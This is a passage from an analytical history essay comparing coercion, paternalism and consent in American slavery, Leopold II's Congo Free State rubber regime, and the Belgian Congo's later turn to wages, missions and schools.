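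The punishment was seldom modest. Besides using the whip, masters could threaten to sell people away from their families, and no law protected slave marriages. Johnson quotes a slaveholder who boasted in an 1838 letter of governing "without the whip by stating to them that I should sell them". Losing a child might be far worse than a flogging, and the master would make money from the sale. Kindness could make the threat more effective, because a master who let people marry and bring up children gave them more to lose, as Jamaican planters did when they allotted gardens.

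Johnson also suspects that slaveholders' talk of family was largely a pose for each other. Much of the evidence for it comes from letters between white people, often about slaves who had died or run away. We can't tell from the letters whether he is right, because masters' conversations with their slaves left far fewer records than their correspondence did. Genovese himself thought that slaveholders needed their slaves' gratitude to see themselves as moral people. On either account, paternalism may have persuaded the masters more than anyone else.

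### A test in wartime

Genovese's and Scott's theories can each explain almost any everyday behaviour. Genovese could treat a burned barn as a form of accommodation, and Scott could treat a respectful bow as a pretence. Scott counted foot-dragging and false compliance among the main weapons of the powerless, but false compliance only works if it looks sincere. Jones tells of a Black preacher who received abolitionist pamphlets in the post and took them straight to the mayor. Jones admired the man's loyalty, but a preacher who hated slavery might have done the same, because keeping the pamphlets was dangerous.

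To tell consent from prudence, we need a situation where they lead people to act differently. A prudent person obeys because the punishment, P, is heavy or because q is high. A person who accepts slavery obeys because the gain from getting free, G, seems small. If the danger falls, those who obeyed out of prudence will leave, while those who consented will stay. Private statements are also useful evidence, but many of the best-known memoirs of slavery are by people who escaped, and they may have been unusual.

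The Civil War made escape much less dangerous. In May 1861 three enslaved men crossed to Fort Monroe, a Union post in Virginia, and its commander refused to return them to their owner. The South had nearly four million enslaved people in 1860, and by the usual estimate about half a million had reached Union lines by the end of the war. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, roughly four in five of them from slave states.

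The share of enslaved people who fled, one in eight, probably understates how many rejected slavery, because most of the four million never came within reach of a Union army. Some masters marched their slaves inland, away from the fighting. People who fled risked capture, and many died of disease in crowded camps. Kentucky gives a better idea of what people did when they had a choice. Slavery remained legal there throughout the war, and enlisting became the surest way out of it. About 24,000 Black Kentuckians joined the army, more than half of the state's Black men of military age.

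Flight is strong evidence that slaves did not consent. Staying is only weak evidence of consent, because people also stayed when they had small children, had nowhere to go or expected the army to come to them. Enlistment is weaker evidence than flight, since Union recruiters sometimes took men by force. No general slave revolt broke out, even though so many white men were away fighting. Prudence is enough to explain this, because rebelling alone was still very dangerous and waiting for the Union army was much safer. Someone sympathetic to Genovese could instead see it as a sign of attachment to masters, but the lack of a revolt doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

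Genovese could also reply that slaveholders had won a kind of assent, and that the war destroyed it. The numbers cannot rule this out, because they do not measure what anyone thought in 1850. Still, assent that disappears as soon as it is safe to leave would have done little to hold slaves once a master gave up his patrols. The owners seem to have misjudged the situation. Genovese wrote that they felt betrayed when their slaves left, which suggests that many of them had believed what they said about family.

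### Why masters began to preach

Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and Genovese thought the ban greatly strengthened paternalism. American slaveholders now depended on births, unlike the Jamaican planters of the previous century, so they had to keep people healthy and let them form families. Consistent with this, the enslaved population rose from 2,009,043 in 1830 to 2,487,113 in 1840, or by almost 24 percent, whereas Jamaica's had needed new captives just to keep from shrinking.

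The timing fits less well, because Jones dates the great revival of interest in the mission to 1829–35, two decades after the ban. His list of what owners would gain includes savings on doctors' bills and lost working days but doesn't mention births. Jamaica lost its legal slave imports at almost the same time, yet white colonists there tore down Baptist chapels after the rising of 1831–32. Depending on births may have given masters a reason to treat people less brutally, but it did not require them to preach. It also raised the price each person could be sold for, which strengthened the threat in the 1838 letter.

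The end of imports probably mattered more because it left masters with people who were much easier to persuade than newly imported captives. By 1830 nearly all enslaved people had grown up in the United States, spoke English and had known white people all their lives. Jones observed that those born in the country had "no religion to renounce" and grew up in their masters' religion.

Evangelical religion explains the timing better. Missionary zeal alone had achieved little. An English society sent its first missionary to South Carolina in 1702, and twelve years later his successor's congregation had eight Black communicants. By the 1820s, Methodists and Baptists were making converts in large numbers. The Methodists counted 42,059 Black members in 1821 and 62,814 in 1830, before most of the planters' missions began. Enslaved people were becoming Christians anyway, and the open question was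 whose Christianity they would learn. Jones warned that they "must and will have" religious teachers, and that if masters did not supply good ones they would follow bad ones. He had in mind the conspiracy that whites in Charleston uncovered in 1822 and Nat Turner's 1831 revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. Many of the Charleston conspirators belonged to an independent Black church, and Turner was a preacher. Jamaica's assembly had outlawed obeah, but Jones proposed to compete with preaching like Turner's.

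Slaveholders may also have been responding to the abolitionists. According to Johnson, Genovese linked paternalist reform to the growing antislavery movement after 1831. Yet planters in two Georgia counties had already formed their associations by the spring of that year, before the abolitionists began their large campaigns. Jones complained that those campaigns set the mission back. Suspicious whites closed schools, stopped meetings and drove some missionaries out, and he saw no recovery until about 1840.

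Abolitionism helps explain why slaveholders talked so much to outsiders about the religious mission to slaves. In a chapter called *Is the System of Religion Which Is Taught the Slave the Gospel?*, the novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe recalled that when English women accused Americans of denying slaves the gospel, Americans indignantly replied that slaves heard it all the time.

### Reading, travel and the post

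Slaveholders also tried to keep certain ideas from the enslaved. Jones wrote that the slave states forbade teaching Black people to read, either by law or by custom. These restrictions hurt his own cause, since Protestants expect believers to read the Bible. In Salem, North Carolina, members of the Moravian Church opened a chapel for Black worshippers in 1823 and started a Sunday school that both children and adults attended eagerly. The state legislature then put keeping people from reading ahead of the mission and banned such teaching, which closed the school and reduced attendance at worship.

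Literacy was dangerous to slaveholders partly because they controlled travel with written passes, which anyone who could write could forge. An enslaved person away from home had to carry a pass, and patrols of white men could whip anyone who did not. After Turner's revolt, Virginia also banned Black people from preaching and from holding religious meetings of their own. These measures gave people fewer chances to learn how many others hated slavery, but they were unlikely to make anyone think better of it.

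In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, based in New York, mailed thousands of pamphlets to the South. A crowd in Charleston took them from the post office and burned them, and the federal postmaster general let Southern postmasters withhold any that arrived later. A few reached Black readers, like the preacher in Jones's story, but the society had addressed most of the pamphlets to white ministers, officials and other prominent men.

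Slaveholders therefore also worried about what white Southerners might come to think. Jones, who was on their side, described a "sleepless vigilance" against any hostile opinion, including opinions that began at home. He wrote that white people had less freedom to discuss slavery than they used to, and that a man who spoke candidly about it risked his popularity. The reason he gave was that "our strength consists in our union". Most white Southerners owned no slaves, but slaveholders needed them for the patrols, the militia and, after 1861, the Confederate army.

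## The Congo Free State: rubber quotas enforced by hostages and armed sentries

Leopold II never set foot in the Congo, whereas most American slaveholders lived close to the people they ruled. In 1885 the European powers accepted him as its sovereign after he promised to suppress the slave trade there and keep the country open to traders of every nation. The Congo belonged to him personally, not to Belgium. He had little money to run it, and the treaty that recognised his claim forbade import duties. Aldwin Roes's *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (2010) describes how, as a result, badly supplied officials took food, porters and ivory from whoever lived near their posts. In the 1890s they began to take rubber, which required the villagers' labour all year round.

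### Four kilos a fortnight

The new pneumatic tyre had made rubber valuable, and the forests of the upper Congo were full of *Landolphia*, a wild rubber vine. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold claimed all "vacant" land for the state, along with whatever grew there. Villagers kept their houses and fields but lost the right to sell what they gathered in the forest. The state also declared that Africans should pay for their own government, and since they had no coin, they would pay their taxes in labour. As Roes puts it, these two principles turned much of the country into an enormous plantation.

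The state had too few staff to work this plantation, so it leased large parts of it to private companies. The two biggest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise, date from 1892. Abir received the forests of the Maringa and Lopori river basins for thirty years, and Anversoise received the Mongala basin for fifty. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) says that Leopold was a majority stakeholder in both.

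A company began by opening a post with one or two European agents, who counted the adult men in the surrounding villages. In Abir's territory, each man then owed four kilos of dry rubber every fortnight, or about a hundred kilos a year, according to the historian Robert Harms, whom Roes quotes. His village also had to feed the post. Elsewhere, according to *The legacy of Rubber* (2026), officials and agents chose the amount themselves and demanded it every week, fortnight or month.

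Men near the Abir post at Baringa spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest, or some 260 days a year. A decree of November 1903 limited forced labour to forty hours a month, or 60 eight-hour days a year. But officials could convert hours into kilos by a complicated scale that gave them wide discretion, and the administration in Brussels told them that revenue should keep rising.

Armed African sentries enforced the quota. Each new post had 25 to 80 riflemen, plus 65 to 100 men with older guns who lived in the villages, according to Lowes and Montero. The sentries flogged or imprisoned men who brought too little rubber, shot some of them, and held relatives hostage until the rubber arrived. If a whole village fell short, the agent could lock up its chief. In July 1902, 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post were in prison. Villages that failed repeatedly could expect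 a punitive expedition, which officials called a *promenade*, or walk. These expeditions burned houses and crops and routinely killed people. Against a large revolt, Abir could call in state troops from Basankusu, who could reach any part of its territory by river steamer within a few days.

The agents who decided how to treat the Congo's workers had almost no stake in keeping them alive. Agents earned bonuses on the rubber they collected, and their promotion and sometimes even the timely arrival of their supplies could depend on it too. A Jamaican planter who worked a man to death lost the price of a new captive, but an agent of Abir had not bought anyone, and he might be back in Europe before the district ran out of people. The regime as a whole had a strong interest in the workers' survival, because the forest was thinly populated and no ships were bringing captives to replace them.

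### Weighing rubber instead of watching work

Rubber gatherers scattered through the forest for days at a time, unlike the gang on a Jamaican sugar estate, where a driver could stand behind the workers and see who was slow. Roes argues that nobody could control the gatherers' labour directly because the state was underdeveloped and the rubber area was huge and thinly populated. But an agent could still weigh the rubber a man brought in without knowing how he had spent the fortnight.

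The State's agent could also check the rubber's quality. *Victims of Belgian Congo Atrocities* pairs the testimony of David Engohahe, a Bolia man, with the British consul Roger Casement's investigation of 1903. Engohahe describes an inspection at Mbongo, where the "State man" stretched the lengths of rubber and threw aside any that split. If the rubber was bad, he might shoot five men from a village of twenty-five, and he sent the others back to make up the quota. He can't have done this every time, because a village would have lost half its men in three deliveries, and he would hardly have needed to if neighbouring villages heard about the shootings.

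A man alone in the forest could also run away, and I think this explains much of the use of hostages. Runaways were hard to catch, and as in Jamaica, rare punishments had to be harsher to deter. But if the sentries already held a man's wife, which took the company only a shed and a guard, they could punish him without catching him. The threat then no longer depended on his chance of being caught.

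Hostage-taking worked only as long as men believed that bringing in the rubber would get their families back. They had to trust the sentries to release the hostages, and the quota had to be one they could meet.

The agents could not watch the sentries much better than they could watch the villagers. They handed out a great deal of ammunition (one Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903) and could not see how it was used, so they demanded a human hand for every bullet. The soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them and delivered them to the European agent as proof of how they had used the bullets. But a soldier could also cut a hand from a living person, or from a child. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) quotes a Danish missionary who heard from a soldier that the commissioner had promised to shorten the men's service if they brought plenty of hands. The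 agents counted hands because they could see them, much as they counted rubber, and the soldiers brought more hands.

Roes notes that forced cotton growing in a later period was equally coercive but did not have the same culture of violence. He uses the comparison to argue that Leopold's land and labour laws cannot explain everything. It also fits an explanation based on supervision, because a cotton field stays in one place and an official can walk round it. Neither explanation covers all of the cruelty. Agents and sentries also raped and tortured people for reasons unrelated to output, because they had power over them and nobody was likely to stop them.

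### What the Congolese were to believe, and what Europeans were

Roes describes the mutilations, surprise raids and summary executions as part of "a repertoire of terror and psychological warfare". Their main purpose was to make people fear punishment for disobedience even where the state was usually absent. The state's posts lay along the rivers and trade routes. People living between them might see only an occasional military column, which lived by plunder and then moved on, so their fear had to last until the next column came.

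Officials also made explicit threats. When people from Inongo cut down rubber vines near Ibali, the district commissioner Jules Jacques told a subordinate to warn them that he would exterminate them to the last man if they did it again. He wanted "absolute submission or complete extinction". Extinction would have left nobody to gather rubber, so Jacques may have expected never to have to carry out the threat. But he may also have meant it, since other officials did destroy villages that owed them rubber.

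Inside the villages, sentries targeted the people who might have organised resistance. Lowes and Montero describe how the head sentry, or *kapita*, established himself by making the heads of the leading families carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves, and by whipping or killing anyone who challenged him. Everyone could see that the headmen could no longer protect anybody. This must have damaged coordination beliefs, because villagers would normally have looked to these men to lead a revolt.

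There is much less sign that anyone tried to make the rubber quota seem just. But Roes notes in a footnote that the state also used negotiation and "persuasion or propaganda" towards the Congolese. As far as he knew in 2010, no one had systematically studied whether these worked. Officials may therefore have tried harder to persuade people than the histories of the atrocities suggest. Some of the names people gave their rulers survive, and they suggest that any such effort failed. People in the upper Congo called the state's men *Ipanga Ngunda*, "he who destroys the country". The Mbole used the same name for them as for the slave raiders from whom the state claimed to have freed them. James C. Scott would probably have counted these names as part of the hidden transcript, except that the Congolese seem to have made little effort to hide them.

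Leopold worked much harder to shape opinion in Europe, where he had a lot to lose. Other governments had accepted his claim because he presented himself as a philanthropist. His officials described forced labour as a tax and an education for people they called lazy. When missionaries and traders began to publish accounts of the atrocities, he paid for a campaign of pamphlets and articles in reply.

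The same ideas circulated among the Europeans who ran the Congo. Roes argues that belief in a civilising mission let officials accept workers' deaths as necessary for progress, and that racism made it easier for them to kill. Southern slaveholders' talk of family may have done something similar for them. In the Congo too, the ideology seems to have persuaded mainly the people who gave the orders, whose belief the regime most needed.

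### Soldiers, sentries and chiefs

Africans did most of the enforcing, under orders from a few Europeans. The state's army, the Force Publique, had white officers and African soldiers. For several years it recruited many of these soldiers by "liberating" slaves in the east, which meant enlisting prisoners of war. The army grew through a series of campaigns. *Les soldats de Bula Matari* (2022), a history of these soldiers, describes how the commander Dhanis left Lusambo in April 1892 with a few hundred men and repeatedly defeated the Swahili-speaking slave and ivory traders whom Europeans called Arabs. The state took over the traders' territory and some of their methods, including, according to Roes, the practice of stationing armed men in villages.

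The companies usually recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo, expecting outsiders to be readier to hurt the villagers. Many were former slaves. They lived well by taking food, livestock and wives from the people they guarded, so the villagers supplied much of what kept the sentries loyal. Fear also kept them loyal. The soldier who spoke to the Danish missionary told him, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber." Roes suggests that some sentries were local men who had to choose between becoming sentries and becoming their victims.

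Plunder and fear kept most sentries in line, but they didn't always work on soldiers. The Belgians executed Ngongo Lutete, an African ally who had brought men into the Force Publique, for suspected treason after a sham trial. In 1895 soldiers connected with him mutinied at Luluabourg, killing several Belgian officers and attacking several stations before the state defeated them. Waweru (2018), an article for general readers, lists flogging by white officers and unpaid wages as their other grievances. *La Force publique et les indigènes* (Maludi 2023) also traces the revolt's origins to the Lutete affair.

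A second revolt followed in 1897, when the vanguard of Dhanis's expedition towards the upper Nile mutinied at Ndirfi. One of the officers, Henri Bodart, left notes on the mutiny's first weeks, which a historian of the revolts discusses in an article on CongoForum.

These mutinies hurt the state much more than most village resistance did. Harms thought Abir had little difficulty containing resistance during its first ten years, whereas Roes counts the mutinies among the reasons sizeable regions stayed outside state control. This fits Hume's remark about a despot's guards. The soldiers had rifles and were used to fighting together. Their complaints were about pay, flogging and the killing of a leader they respected, so it mattered to the state whether they thought they were being treated fairly. The state survived because it had other soldiers willing to fight the mutineers.

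The state also needed chiefs. Those who refused to support the rubber quotas risked death, and outsiders replaced them. Lowes and Montero quote the historians Jean Stengers and Jan Vansina, who wrote that chiefs under Leopold "did not need to have any traditional legitimacy". More powerful rulers could bargain with the state. Lumpungu, a Songye chief, kept much of his independence, and leaders like him often passed the state's demands on to weaker neighbours.

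### One king and two countries

While his agents were taking hostages in the Congo, Leopold was a fairly progressive king of Belgium. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. He supported a large public works programme in 1886 and an 1889 law banning factory work for children under twelve. Bueno de Mesquita argues that he governed the two countries so differently because he needed many supporters in Belgium and very few in the Congo.

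This applies selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. Suppose he has 1,000 to spend. If W is 10, he can give each supporter 100. If W is 100,000, each would get 0.01, so he does better to spend the money on something everyone can use, such as a railway. The ratio of W to S affects loyalty. If a ruler needs 10 supporters out of a possible 1,000, a supporter who helps a rival take power has roughly a 1 percent chance of a place in the rival's coalition, so he will probably stay loyal even if the current ruler keeps most of the money.

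Leopold inherited a parliament and an electorate in Belgium, but in the Congo he depended only on a few men he paid. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both countries at the same time. To test whether racism explains the difference in how Leopold ruled them, he compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole on an enormous scale and left most people poor.

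I find the basic contrast convincing, but the experiment is far from perfect. Leopold's character was the same in both places, but almost everything else differed, including their wealth and their distance from him. Belgium also fits the theory less well than it first appears to. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and probably few of the workers who gained the right to strike were among them. Mobutu's record shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without being a white racist, but racism may still have mattered under Leopold, whose courts punished crimes against Africans very lightly.

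The theory also explains neglect better than terror. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' support has no reason to build them schools, but that doesn't obviously explain why he would take them hostage. Leopold's agents took hostages because they needed rubber and only the villagers could gather it. Bueno de Mesquita says that rulers are especially likely to narrow their coalition when they can live off natural resources without taxing labour much more heavily. Mobutu had copper and foreign aid, while Leopold relied on rubber, a natural resource that took a great deal of labour to collect.

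Roes objects to any account that puts Leopold at the centre. Campaigners abroad had made him a villain, and after his death Belgians made him a hero, so he remained the main character in both versions. Roes argues that junior officers, sentries and African allies often improvised the violence for their own reasons, and that it varied greatly between districts. In some areas officials collected tribute by negotiation. Leopold's incentives can explain why he pressed for revenue and why nobody restrained him, but they were the same in every district, so they can't explain these differences. Roes accepts that Leopold's pressure made things worse and that high officials ordered some of the killing.

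The theory's wider evidence is weaker than it once looked. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had used data from many countries to show that the size of the winning coalition matters even after allowing for how democratic a country is. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in the method. The two measures are closely related, with a correlation of about 0.8. Suppose that some outcome depends on both coalition size W and democracy D:

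y = aW + bD

Suppose also that D equals cW plus a remainder. The original study used only the remainder in place of D. The estimated effect of W then becomes a + bc instead of a, the same as if the study had left democracy out. When Clarke and Stone restored the full democracy measure, 28 of the 70 published results for coalition size lost statistical significance and another 5 reversed direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. One published estimate, that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in those with the smallest, was more than four times too high.

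Clarke and Stone acknowledge that the theory could still be right and that the data may be too crude to show it. Their criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between Belgium and the Congo, but that comparison is now more or less the only evidence for the theory.

### How many people died

The most common estimate is that the Congo lost about half its population, or ten million people. Lowes and Montero repeat it and date the deaths to the years from 1880 to 1920, a period almost twice as long as Leopold's rule. No one took a census at the start. Sceptics such as Stengers point out that some of the largest totals are based on guesses by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, and that epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox killed huge numbers of people.

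Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A population can shrink because people are killed, die of hunger or disease, leave, or have fewer children. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million "may have been killed" to enrich Leopold and his associates, which suggests murder. Adam Hochschild, who did the most to make the figure famous, lists several causes and does not attribute all the deaths to violence.

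Roes thinks a firm death toll cannot be established but rejects the idea that the epidemics absolve the regime. Men who spent most of the month in the forest could not tend their fields, and soldiers burned or ate the crops. Engohahe remembered that the State man forbade people to harvest their own gardens and kept the food for his followers. Hungry, exhausted people died more easily of disease, which the state's river traffic helped spread. The population also fell sharply in some places that the main epidemics never reached. Roes draws a comparison with the Congo's more recent wars, in which one study attributed only 0.4 percent of an estimated 5.4 million deaths directly to violence.

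Historians also disagree about whether to call this genocide. Those who object to the term say that nobody planned to exterminate the Congolese, which seems right, because Leopold's income depended on their work. But the state still ran a system that killed the workers it needed, in part because it left their treatment to men who were paid by the kilo of rubber.

### Chiefs and trust a century later

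Lowes and Montero looked for lasting effects by comparing places on either side of the old concession borders. The state had used river basins to draw the borders of Abir and Anversoise because Europeans had mapped little of the interior. Judging by the surviving data, villages just inside and just outside the borders were otherwise much alike. If people on the two sides differ today, the concessions are a likely cause.

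In household surveys from 2007 and 2014, covering places within 100 kilometres of the former concessions' borders, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people outside, against an average of around five. They were also about 26 percent less wealthy, and children and women were shorter for their age by roughly nine percentile points. Because river basins might differ from the land around them for other reasons, Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison on other large basins in the country, and most showed smaller gaps. They could not measure how many people fled across the borders during the rubber years, but they calculate that only a very high rate of migration by the most able could explain the results. People outside the concessions also lived through violence and forced labour, so the comparison probably understates the full damage.

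To find out why the gap had lasted, Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town founded in the 1920s near the border of the Anversoise concession. About half had ancestral villages inside a former concession. The chiefs of those villages were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected than chiefs of villages outside the concessions, and more likely to have inherited the position. They also did less to maintain roads and schools and to settle disputes. The companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with compliant ones, and Lowes and Montero think the concessions also created ruling lineages that still dominate village politics.

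Lowes and Montero had also expected to find less trust, because earlier research linked the slave trade to mistrust in Africa. Instead, people from the former concessions said they trusted others more and felt closer to them, and were more likely to think that income should be shared. The result for trust is statistically significant only when the comparison includes villages up to 100 kilometres from the border. In one experiment, people could take part of what a stranger had earned in a game, and those from the concessions took 5 to 7 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for redistribution, and the survey answers fit that reading, but it could also reflect a greater willingness to take what others have earned.

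Their explanation is that people relied on each other when their chiefs could no longer protect them. Men of the same age group, for instance, made pacts to help each other on the long trips to find rubber. If that is right, the sentries broke the chiefs' power without destroying villagers' trust in one another, and terror damaged people's ability to cooperate less than a ruler might have hoped. But a survey taken more than a century later can't measure how much villagers trusted each other in 1900.

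### Exhausted vines and annexation

The rubber system destroyed its own supplies. *Landolphia* vines are delicate, and men under threat had no reason to tap them carefully. By 1905 the upper Congo had almost none left. As vines became scarcer, men had to walk further for the same four kilos, and eventually many could not find any vines at all. The threats then began to become less effective, because a man who will be flogged whether or not he spends ten days searching has much less reason to search, and more reason to run away or fight.

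Many people moved away, killed sentries and company agents, or cut down vines so that nobody could send them to collect more. Cutting vines was dangerous, but it destroyed the source of rubber, the only thing the company wanted from the district. Officials usually answered with more violence, which left fewer people to gather what rubber remained.

Abir and Anversoise gave up their concessions in 1906. Reformers in Britain and Belgium have generally received the credit, but Harms (1975), in *The End of Red Rubber*, argues that their reforms were ineffective and that Abir's system had already broken down for lack of rubber. The vines lasted longer in other regions, and state and company agents in the Kasai and Lomami were still collecting rubber by force after 1908.

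Foreign pressure did more to end Leopold's own rule. In 1904 Casement's report came out and the journalist Edmund Dene Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association, which showed photographs of mutilated people at lantern lectures. Leopold had to appoint a commission of inquiry. It heard 258 African witnesses, and its 1905 report made the Congo a political issue in Belgium as well. The Congolese could not vote in Brussels or threaten the king there, but their testimony damaged his reputation among people who could.

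Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908. Officials announced a clean break, and in 1910 the new king, Albert I, said that Belgians no longer colonised as they once had. Van Oost and Henriet report in *After Red Rubber* that Morel saw "no change whatsoever". The government did make one important change, at least on paper, when it began replacing the labour tax with money taxes between 1908 and 1910.

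## The Belgian Congo after 1908: why wages, missions and schools were added to force

The Belgian law that set up the new colony in October 1908 banned forced labour for private companies. In March 1910 the government began abolishing the rubber tax, one zone at a time. Yet soldiers went on killing villagers in the rubber districts for years. By the late 1920s, a copper company in Katanga, far to the south, was lending its workers money to marry, paying them a bonus for every baby and feeding their schoolchildren. The colonial state, the company's majority shareholder, had not given up force, so the puzzle is why it started paying for other things too, and why only in some places.

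### Aruwimi, 1908–1914

Van Oost and Henriet use official reports and personnel files to reconstruct three episodes in Aruwimi, a rubber district about twice the size of Belgium. In one, agents of the Compagnie du Lomami, a concession company, toured the villages with armed escorts to make people collect rubber. The company had 43 commercial agents in 1908, more than the state had officials in the whole district. In July 1908, a few months before annexation, a village guard reported that his people could not deliver their tax in cassava bread because the company's white agents had taken all the women away to work. Three years later villagers were still shooting arrows at the agents, and the agents were still firing on them. Van Oost and Henriet think the violence may even have got worse, because so few rubber vines were left.

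The state's own men killed more people. In April 1910 the district commissioner, Lund, sent a hundred soldiers against five villages that he suspected of plotting against a police post at Lokilo. One officer remembered the order as "kill as many natives as you can". The soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Three days after the operation ended, King Albert gave his speech about a more Christian way of colonising. Another operation in the district that year killed 258. Lund told the minister in Brussels that there had been no other way. He wanted to make an example, as officials of the Free State had before him.

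The third episode is about Joseph Dandoy, a civil servant who forced a girl of about twelve, Bolusia, to live with him by threatening to arrest her father. Soldiers later accused him of abusing their wives. The courts acquitted him over Bolusia, but the ministry removed him in 1914 and recorded illness as the reason he left. Van Oost and Henriet argue that his superiors worried less about the women than about the soldiers, whose anger could turn them against their officers. This worry was reasonable, since soldiers had mutinied in the 1890s.

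Annexation did change what officials had to explain. The government investigated Lund because his reports didn't make sense, and because socialists in parliament, British consuls and the Congo Reform Association were looking for a new scandal. Lund's successor told a subordinate to "inspire not fear, but trust". But nobody prosecuted Lund, and the new policy relied on chiefs as intermediaries at least as much as on trust. Aruwimi had 55 official chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and sub-chiefs by 1912. They collected taxes, supplied men for public works and reported anything unusual. Villagers needed permission to leave a chief's territory.

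### Katanga: from six-month tickets to families

The Union Minière du Haut Katanga, the copper company, began production in 1912. It needed between ten and twenty thousand workers, but the region was thinly populated and its farmers had no reason to become miners. According to Juif and Frankema (2016), in *From coercion to compensation*, a recruiter arrived in a village with soldiers, gave the chief presents and set a quota, usually double the number of men needed, because half would desert. The chief picked the men he feared or liked least and received ten francs for each. Between 1913 and 1917, 7 to 14 percent of the mine's workers died every year. In 1922 the colonial government made it legal to whip workers who didn't fulfil their contracts.

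Even so, the company could not find enough men in the Congo. In the early 1920s nearly half its workers came from Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), the British colony across the border. Most of these men stayed about six months. In 1925 the Rhodesian government limited this recruitment to keep workers for its own new copper mines.

The company responded by trying to keep the workers it had. It replaced the short contracts with three-year ones, which covered 98 percent of the workforce by 1931, and encouraged men to bring their families to its compounds. Officials called this policy stabilisation. The company advanced unmarried men the bride price when they signed, ran clinics for infants and gave schoolchildren three cooked meals a day. The compounds had 28 women for every 100 men in the early 1920s and 55 in the 1930s. The number of children rose from 940 in 1926 to 4,457 in 1930.

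Wages rose too. Juif and Frankema calculate that a year's pay, including rations, would cover a family's barest needs once or twice over in the early 1920s and seven or eight times over in the late 1950s. By then, copper miners were among the best-paid manual workers in sub-Saharan Africa.

Recruiters kept pressuring men into work until the 1960s, though less brutally and in smaller numbers. Under the 1928 pay scale, recruits from Ruanda-Urundi, the Belgian territory to the east, started at 1.50 francs a day and could reach 3, while the best-paid volunteers got 25.

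A house, a wage and a school for his children gave a man something to lose by deserting, as provision grounds had on Jamaican plantations. They cost the employer far more than provision grounds had cost the planters. A compound manager from a Rhodesian mine wrote enviously in 1938 that Union Minière had women and children "under their discipline and control".

### Schools, cotton and a prophet

Belgian officials had practical reasons to want schools. In 1916 the colonial minister, Jules Renkin, wrote to the governor-general that replacing white staff with "committed and skilled blacks" would bring incredible financial, political and economic progress. Rozenberg Quarterly's *When Congo Wants To Go To School* quotes the letter and traces the policy that followed. In July 1922 a later minister, the liberal Louis Franck, set up a commission to plan a school system. It left teaching to the Catholic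 missions, partly because they were much cheaper than a state network. Franck also believed that religion could shape Africans' morals more strongly than anything else.

The resulting 1924 plan aimed to "educate" more than to "instruct". Juif (2019), in *Mining, Paternalism and the Spread of Education in the Congo since 1920*, explains that this meant teaching diligence and a work ethic. Most pupils attended for two years, learned very basic reading and arithmetic in an African language, and spent much of their time on manual work. A few went on to train as teachers, clerks or craftsmen. About 134,000 children were in state-funded schools in 1930, more than nine in ten of them boys, and that number nearly tripled by 1946. But the colony had no general secondary schools until 1949, and only sixteen Congolese had university degrees at independence in 1960.

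So the Belgians gave many people a little schooling. Juif reports that the authorities tried to control what schools taught because they feared that education could awaken anti-colonial feeling. They wanted workers who could read a label and turn up on time. But it would have been hard to train large numbers of them without some also becoming able to read a newspaper or the Bible and draw their own conclusions.

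Simon Kimbangu was one of them. He came from Nkamba, in the west of the colony, and British Baptists had taught him to read the Bible. In the spring of 1921 he began to heal the sick, and thousands of people left their fields, jobs and mission hospitals to see him. He told them to give up charms and polygamy, as missionaries had been asking them to do for decades. But some followers expected the Europeans to leave, and officials saw that an unarmed man had emptied workplaces across a district. They tried to arrest him in June, but he escaped, and he gave himself up in September. A military court sentenced him to death, but King Albert commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. Kimbangu spent thirty years in prison in Elisabethville, the copper company's city, and died there in 1951.

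Kimbangu had used no violence, so his sentence makes more sense as a response to coordination beliefs. The crowds at Nkamba showed everyone who came how many others would drop their work for an African leader. The government could not make people forget this. It could only imprison Kimbangu and deport his followers, which it did for decades. The episode also shows that officials wanted Congolese people to be Christians only under European supervision, much as Charles Colcock Jones had wanted for the enslaved people of Georgia.

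Cotton growers faced both persuasion and force. From 1917 the government made villagers in many regions plant cotton and sell it at fixed prices to companies that faced no competition. Officials and company agents praised the crop in speeches and songs, gave prizes to good growers and later showed films. They also fined or imprisoned people who did not plant it, which suggests that they did not expect persuasion alone to work.

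### Effort, care and the cost of guards

Some economists think the nature of the work explains when employers use force. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes effort, which an overseer can see, from care for the tools, the animals and the product, whose absence may not show until something breaks. With enough supervision, the threat of pain will make people dig faster, but it works badly for careful work, partly because frightened people think less clearly. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. People who resent their treatment can also do a lot of damage on purpose and call it an accident. Rewards work better for such tasks because they give workers a reason to want the job done well.

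Fenoaltea's examples come mostly from slavery. In the silver mines of Potosí, in Spanish South America, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while free men did the skilled cutting at the seam. Slave-worked ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred bonuses to the whip, but mines there did not. He calculates that on farms in the American South around 1860, the tools, animals, buildings and other things that careless or hostile workers might damage came to about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the improvements to the land alone were worth about as much as the slave who tended it. The Roman writer Columella advised against chain gangs and wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty.

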